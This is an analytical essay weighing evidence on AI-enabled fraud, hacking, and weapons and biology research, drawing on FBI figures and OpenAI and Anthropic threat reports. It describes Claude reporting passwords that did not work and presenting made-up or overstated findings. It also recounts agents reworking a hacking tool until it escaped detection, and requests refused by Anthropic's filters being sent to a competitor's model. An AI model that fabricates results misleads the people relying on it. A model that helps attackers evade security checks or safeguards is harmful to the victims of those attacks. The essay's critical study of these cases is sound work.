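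The transfers came to HK$200 million, or $25.6 million. Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The victim therefore confirmed both the loss and the use of AI, which does not happen in any of the chat logs. The employee had been suspicious at first, and seeing familiar faces in the meeting probably helped to overcome that. Arup is thus a stronger example than most of a loss caused by AI, although fraudsters also take large sums from companies using only email.

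A company that runs a text model might have seen none of this, because cloning a voice or swapping a face takes different software, which a fraudster can get elsewhere and sometimes run on a private computer. At most, the company would have seen a draft of the invitation or a question about the software. In a separate operation aimed at Americans, OpenAI found that the operators had asked ChatGPT for guidance on face-swapping.

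But brief video calls with a swapped face were routine in the scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports therefore probably understate the role of faked faces and voices in fraud, while the press-based counts over-represent cases that involve them.

### What the FBI counts as "AI-related"

Official figures cover fraud with AI tools of every kind. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints to its centre and 4% of the losses. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not anyone has established that the scammer used it.

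The label leaves out victims who never noticed the AI, and it could include someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people.

The $632 million in AI-related investment losses is a small part of the more than $8 billion that victims lost to investment fraud overall. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams used no AI. The insider interviews are better evidence. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. If ChatGPT is as common in those groups as the insiders reported, AI was involved in far more than $632 million of losses.

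If AI made each fraud more lucrative, the AI-related complaints should show larger losses. Dividing the FBI's losses by its complaints gives a mixed result:

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related share of losses | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
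| Romance and similar | 626 | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech support | 574 | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |

Average losses were higher with AI in three of these categories and lower in two. The largest difference was in business email compromise, where a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to get someone to transfer money. That average is based on only 135 complaints, so a few large losses can change it a lot. Adding one the size of Arup's would raise it to about $411,000.

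The FBI's figures are even less useful for measuring fraud by false job applicants. The FBI defines employment fraud as a case in which someone believes they have a legitimate job and then loses or launders money. An employer that pays wages to a North Korean working under a false name doesn't fit that definition.

### Added losses

None of these sources estimates how much less victims would have lost without AI. That amount could be more or less than the $893 million. It could be less because some of those victims would have fallen for the same scam if a person had written it.

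The FBI's yearly totals show no obvious jump after chatbots arrived. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, then took three years to double, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. Growth might have slowed further without AI, and the totals depend on how many victims complain. The FBI did not track AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024, so the $893 million can't be compared with an earlier figure.

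AI could increase total losses by bringing in more victims, even if scammers take no more from each one. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT let them write to people in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages with native-level fluency. That probably opened up some new targets. But scammers could already use translation software, and time spent on Spanish speakers leaves less for other targets. An investigator would need a scam centre's real accounts from before and after it adopted AI to tell whether losses rose or just shifted to different victims. No AI company has published such accounts.

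## Hacking, and the rarer cases in weapons and biology

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. They mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, and write or debug simple code. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what existing tools without AI could do. Within two years, some attackers were using a model to carry out much of a break-in.

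### From assistant to operator

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data and extort the victims. An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to run commands, to carry out a task over many steps. The criminal set the goals, gave Claude standing instructions and misled it about the purpose of the work. Claude looked for weak points, helped during live break-ins, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It also helped decide which data to take, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes, which contained demands for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and threats to publish the data.

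Anthropic says the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. News stories often leave out "potentially" and report 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them paid a ransom. The ransom notes in its report are simulations, so outsiders can't match them to notes that victims received.

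Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude mapped the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

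Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it doesn't explain what counts as a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes, at most 14% of the total time, reviewing the results and approving the attack. Because the person still made the decision to break in, these percentages are a better guide to how much labour was saved than to who was in control.

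Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among the 30 or so targets. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its findings, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The Russian espionage case that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved more automation. Agents set up websites and sent phishing emails, which trick people into giving up access to their accounts. They watched for people who fell for the emails, ran commands inside victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software recognised one of the group's hacking tools, agents reworked the tool until it escaped detection. Scheduled jobs maintained some of the stolen access without human involvement.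 People mainly adjusted the agents' instructions, although Anthropic notes that a human also made each targeting decision.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance. In the confirmed thefts, the group took email from at least eight organisations, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

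Giving the AI more autonomy didn't always lead to more damage. Anthropic says that in several of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 report, a person directed every step.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's case studies cover a few striking operations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a wider view, analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

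Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Of them, 560 (67%) used Claude to help develop malware, and about 65% used it to help disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Operations like the Chinese and Russian campaigns are therefore unusual even among accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The score adds these components, so an account can score highly even if investigators know of no victim. Guru and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction that an attack will succeed.

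The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more users asking for help with work inside networks. These explanations are hard to separate, because investigators who get better at spotting live intrusions will also find more of them. The study also found that the riskiest users were those working inside networks, but this is probably partly circular, since the scoring gives such work the most weight.

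The sample doesn't represent attackers in general. It has the usual gaps of company records and leaves out banned users whose activity was documented too thinly to classify.

### Speed, scale and new capability

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive capability from its models. Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual operators. The companies were describing different cases and meant different things by capability.

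OpenAI described three hacking cases in its October report: a Russian-speaking malware developer, a group of Korean-language users, and a Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and debug its tools. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the users mostly asked for code that could also have had innocent uses. OpenAI could not verify what they did with the code elsewhere. The cases are reasonable evidence about a chatbot that helps with code, but little evidence about what an agent can do during a live break-in.

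OpenAI's test for novelty is also demanding, because it counts only what users could not have got from public sources. Suppose a beginner fails for months to build working malware from online guides, then succeeds in a day with a model. By OpenAI's test the beginner has gained nothing novel, but they can now carry out attacks they couldn't before. Anthropic is concerned with this gain in what an individual can do, so both companies could be right.

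There is good evidence that AI makes hackers faster. During the Chinese campaign, Claude made several requests per second at its peak, which no human operator could match. In one of the 2026 cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic doesn't say how long the same people would have taken without AI, so the time saved is unknown.

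Several cases also suggest that AI can increase the scale of attacks. After breaching a software provider, one ShinyHunters affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. But some of that scale came from the choice of victim, since a single break-in at a provider that stores data for hundreds of organisations can expose them all, whether or not the intruder uses AI.

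New capability is the hardest to establish. The best evidence is the number of organisations that small teams and individuals managed to attack:

| Case | Who was behind it | Organisations targeted | Confirmed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | One criminal | At least 17 potentially affected | Number not given |
| Espionage, 2025 | Suspected Chinese state group | About 30 | A handful |
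| Espionage, 2026 | Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| Espionage, 2026 | Chinese-speaking group that included students | About 50 | At least 3 |
| Political hacking, 2026 | One French speaker | 42 | At least 14 |

The French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and the software companies that serve them. Working alone, this person stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The attacks used a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and Claude helped write and debug the code to exploit it. This case makes it harder to extend OpenAI's 2025 conclusion to 2026, because an attacker can't look up an undocumented flaw. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude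 or the hacktivist found the flaw, or how skilled the hacktivist already was.

The Chinese-speaking group had Claude search for unknown flaws around the clock, and one line of work produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. CyberScoop attributes this to two undergraduates. Anthropic says they were part of a larger group, and that one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

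Anthropic also concedes part of OpenAI's point. None of the operations in its 2026 report relied on an entirely new technique, and the attackers mostly used familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Anthropic says AI has instead changed the cost of the labour these operations require.

The cases are good evidence for the narrower claim that one person with a model can now do the amount of work that used to need a team. They don't establish that individuals have caught up with states. The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, probably a higher rate than in the suspected Chinese state campaign, but a political party's website may be much easier to enter than a government ministry. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, which leaves out lone operators who used the same models and failed.

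Across the 832 accounts, Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between users' technical skill and the rest of their risk score. That fits the idea that unskilled people can get a lot of help, but it can't settle the question either, because the score doesn't measure whether their attacks worked.

### What outsiders could check

Some researchers openly disbelieved the November 2025 report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Another critic complained that Anthropic had emphasised how intruders could use its AI and given defenders little.

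LeCun's accusation is about motive and doesn't identify an error in the findings. But Anthropic has a commercial interest, and it ends its report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. The complaint about defenders was fair, because the report contains no technical indicators that a security team could search for, names no victims and doesn't set out the evidence for blaming a Chinese state group. In 2026 Anthropic called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which is more cautious than its original wording.

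The September 2026 report is considerably better. It gives technical indicators for several of the hacking cases, as Martin noted, and Microsoft (2026) had already described part of the Russian operation. In July, Microsoft reported that hackers had tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and other venues in several countries to reach travellers' devices and accounts. It attributed the campaign to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard because of similarities in technique and choice of victims. Anthropic identified the same hotel campaign in its own records.

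This is much better evidence than a single company's account. Microsoft could observe affected networks, whereas Anthropic mostly saw the attackers' requests. The security firm ReliaQuest had also published findings on part of the activity eight days before Microsoft did. But Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so the accounts aren't fully independent.

The match is also stronger evidence of who carried out the operations than of what the AI did. Microsoft writes that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations but gives no breakdown, so the claim that agents ran most of the steps still depends on Anthropic's logs. The new report adds no indicators or outside confirmation for the 2025 Chinese campaign, so the original criticism of that case stands.

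### Weapons and biology

Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases, users had Claude help design weapons or write software for them. The other two involved buying restricted goods for Russian customers and gathering intelligence on foreign weapons.

The team in Yemen got furthest. It used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the team asked Claude why. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many, but not all, of the team's requests. The company found no evidence of a working weapon in the field. Closing the accounts may not end the project, because the team had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

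A small group of Russian freelancers built software for a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets without a person's approval. Anthropic reports that the group had tested the software in simulation and loaded it onto real circuit boards, but mentions no flight, though Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, refers to the discovery of "Russian drones". In China, one user drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another went through 12 versions of software for planning attacks on air defences, with a default scenario set in Taiwan.

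Anthropic doesn't link any of the six cases to a death or injury. It might not find out about one, because an army that adopted the software would have no reason to tell Anthropic.

The five biology cases are harder to classify. Three involve viruses and two involve venoms or toxins, and all of the research could serve medicine as well as weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It treats their efforts to hide as a warning sign. They had to conceal their location to use Claude because Anthropic doesn't offer it in their countries, but that restriction doesn't explain why one researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in official progress reports.

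Claude's contribution varied. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily. The platform the researchers used then began sending refused requests to a competitor's model. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results. In a bird flu project, the filters restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weaker models, which the company judges gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning. For another user, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.

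The filters mostly let the venom and toxin research through, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known biological weapons. The company concludes that filters alone can't separate good from bad uses of such research, and that it needs to check who its users are.

Anthropic reports no finished weapon, release or injury from any of the five cases, and does not present them as evidence of an imminent threat. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.
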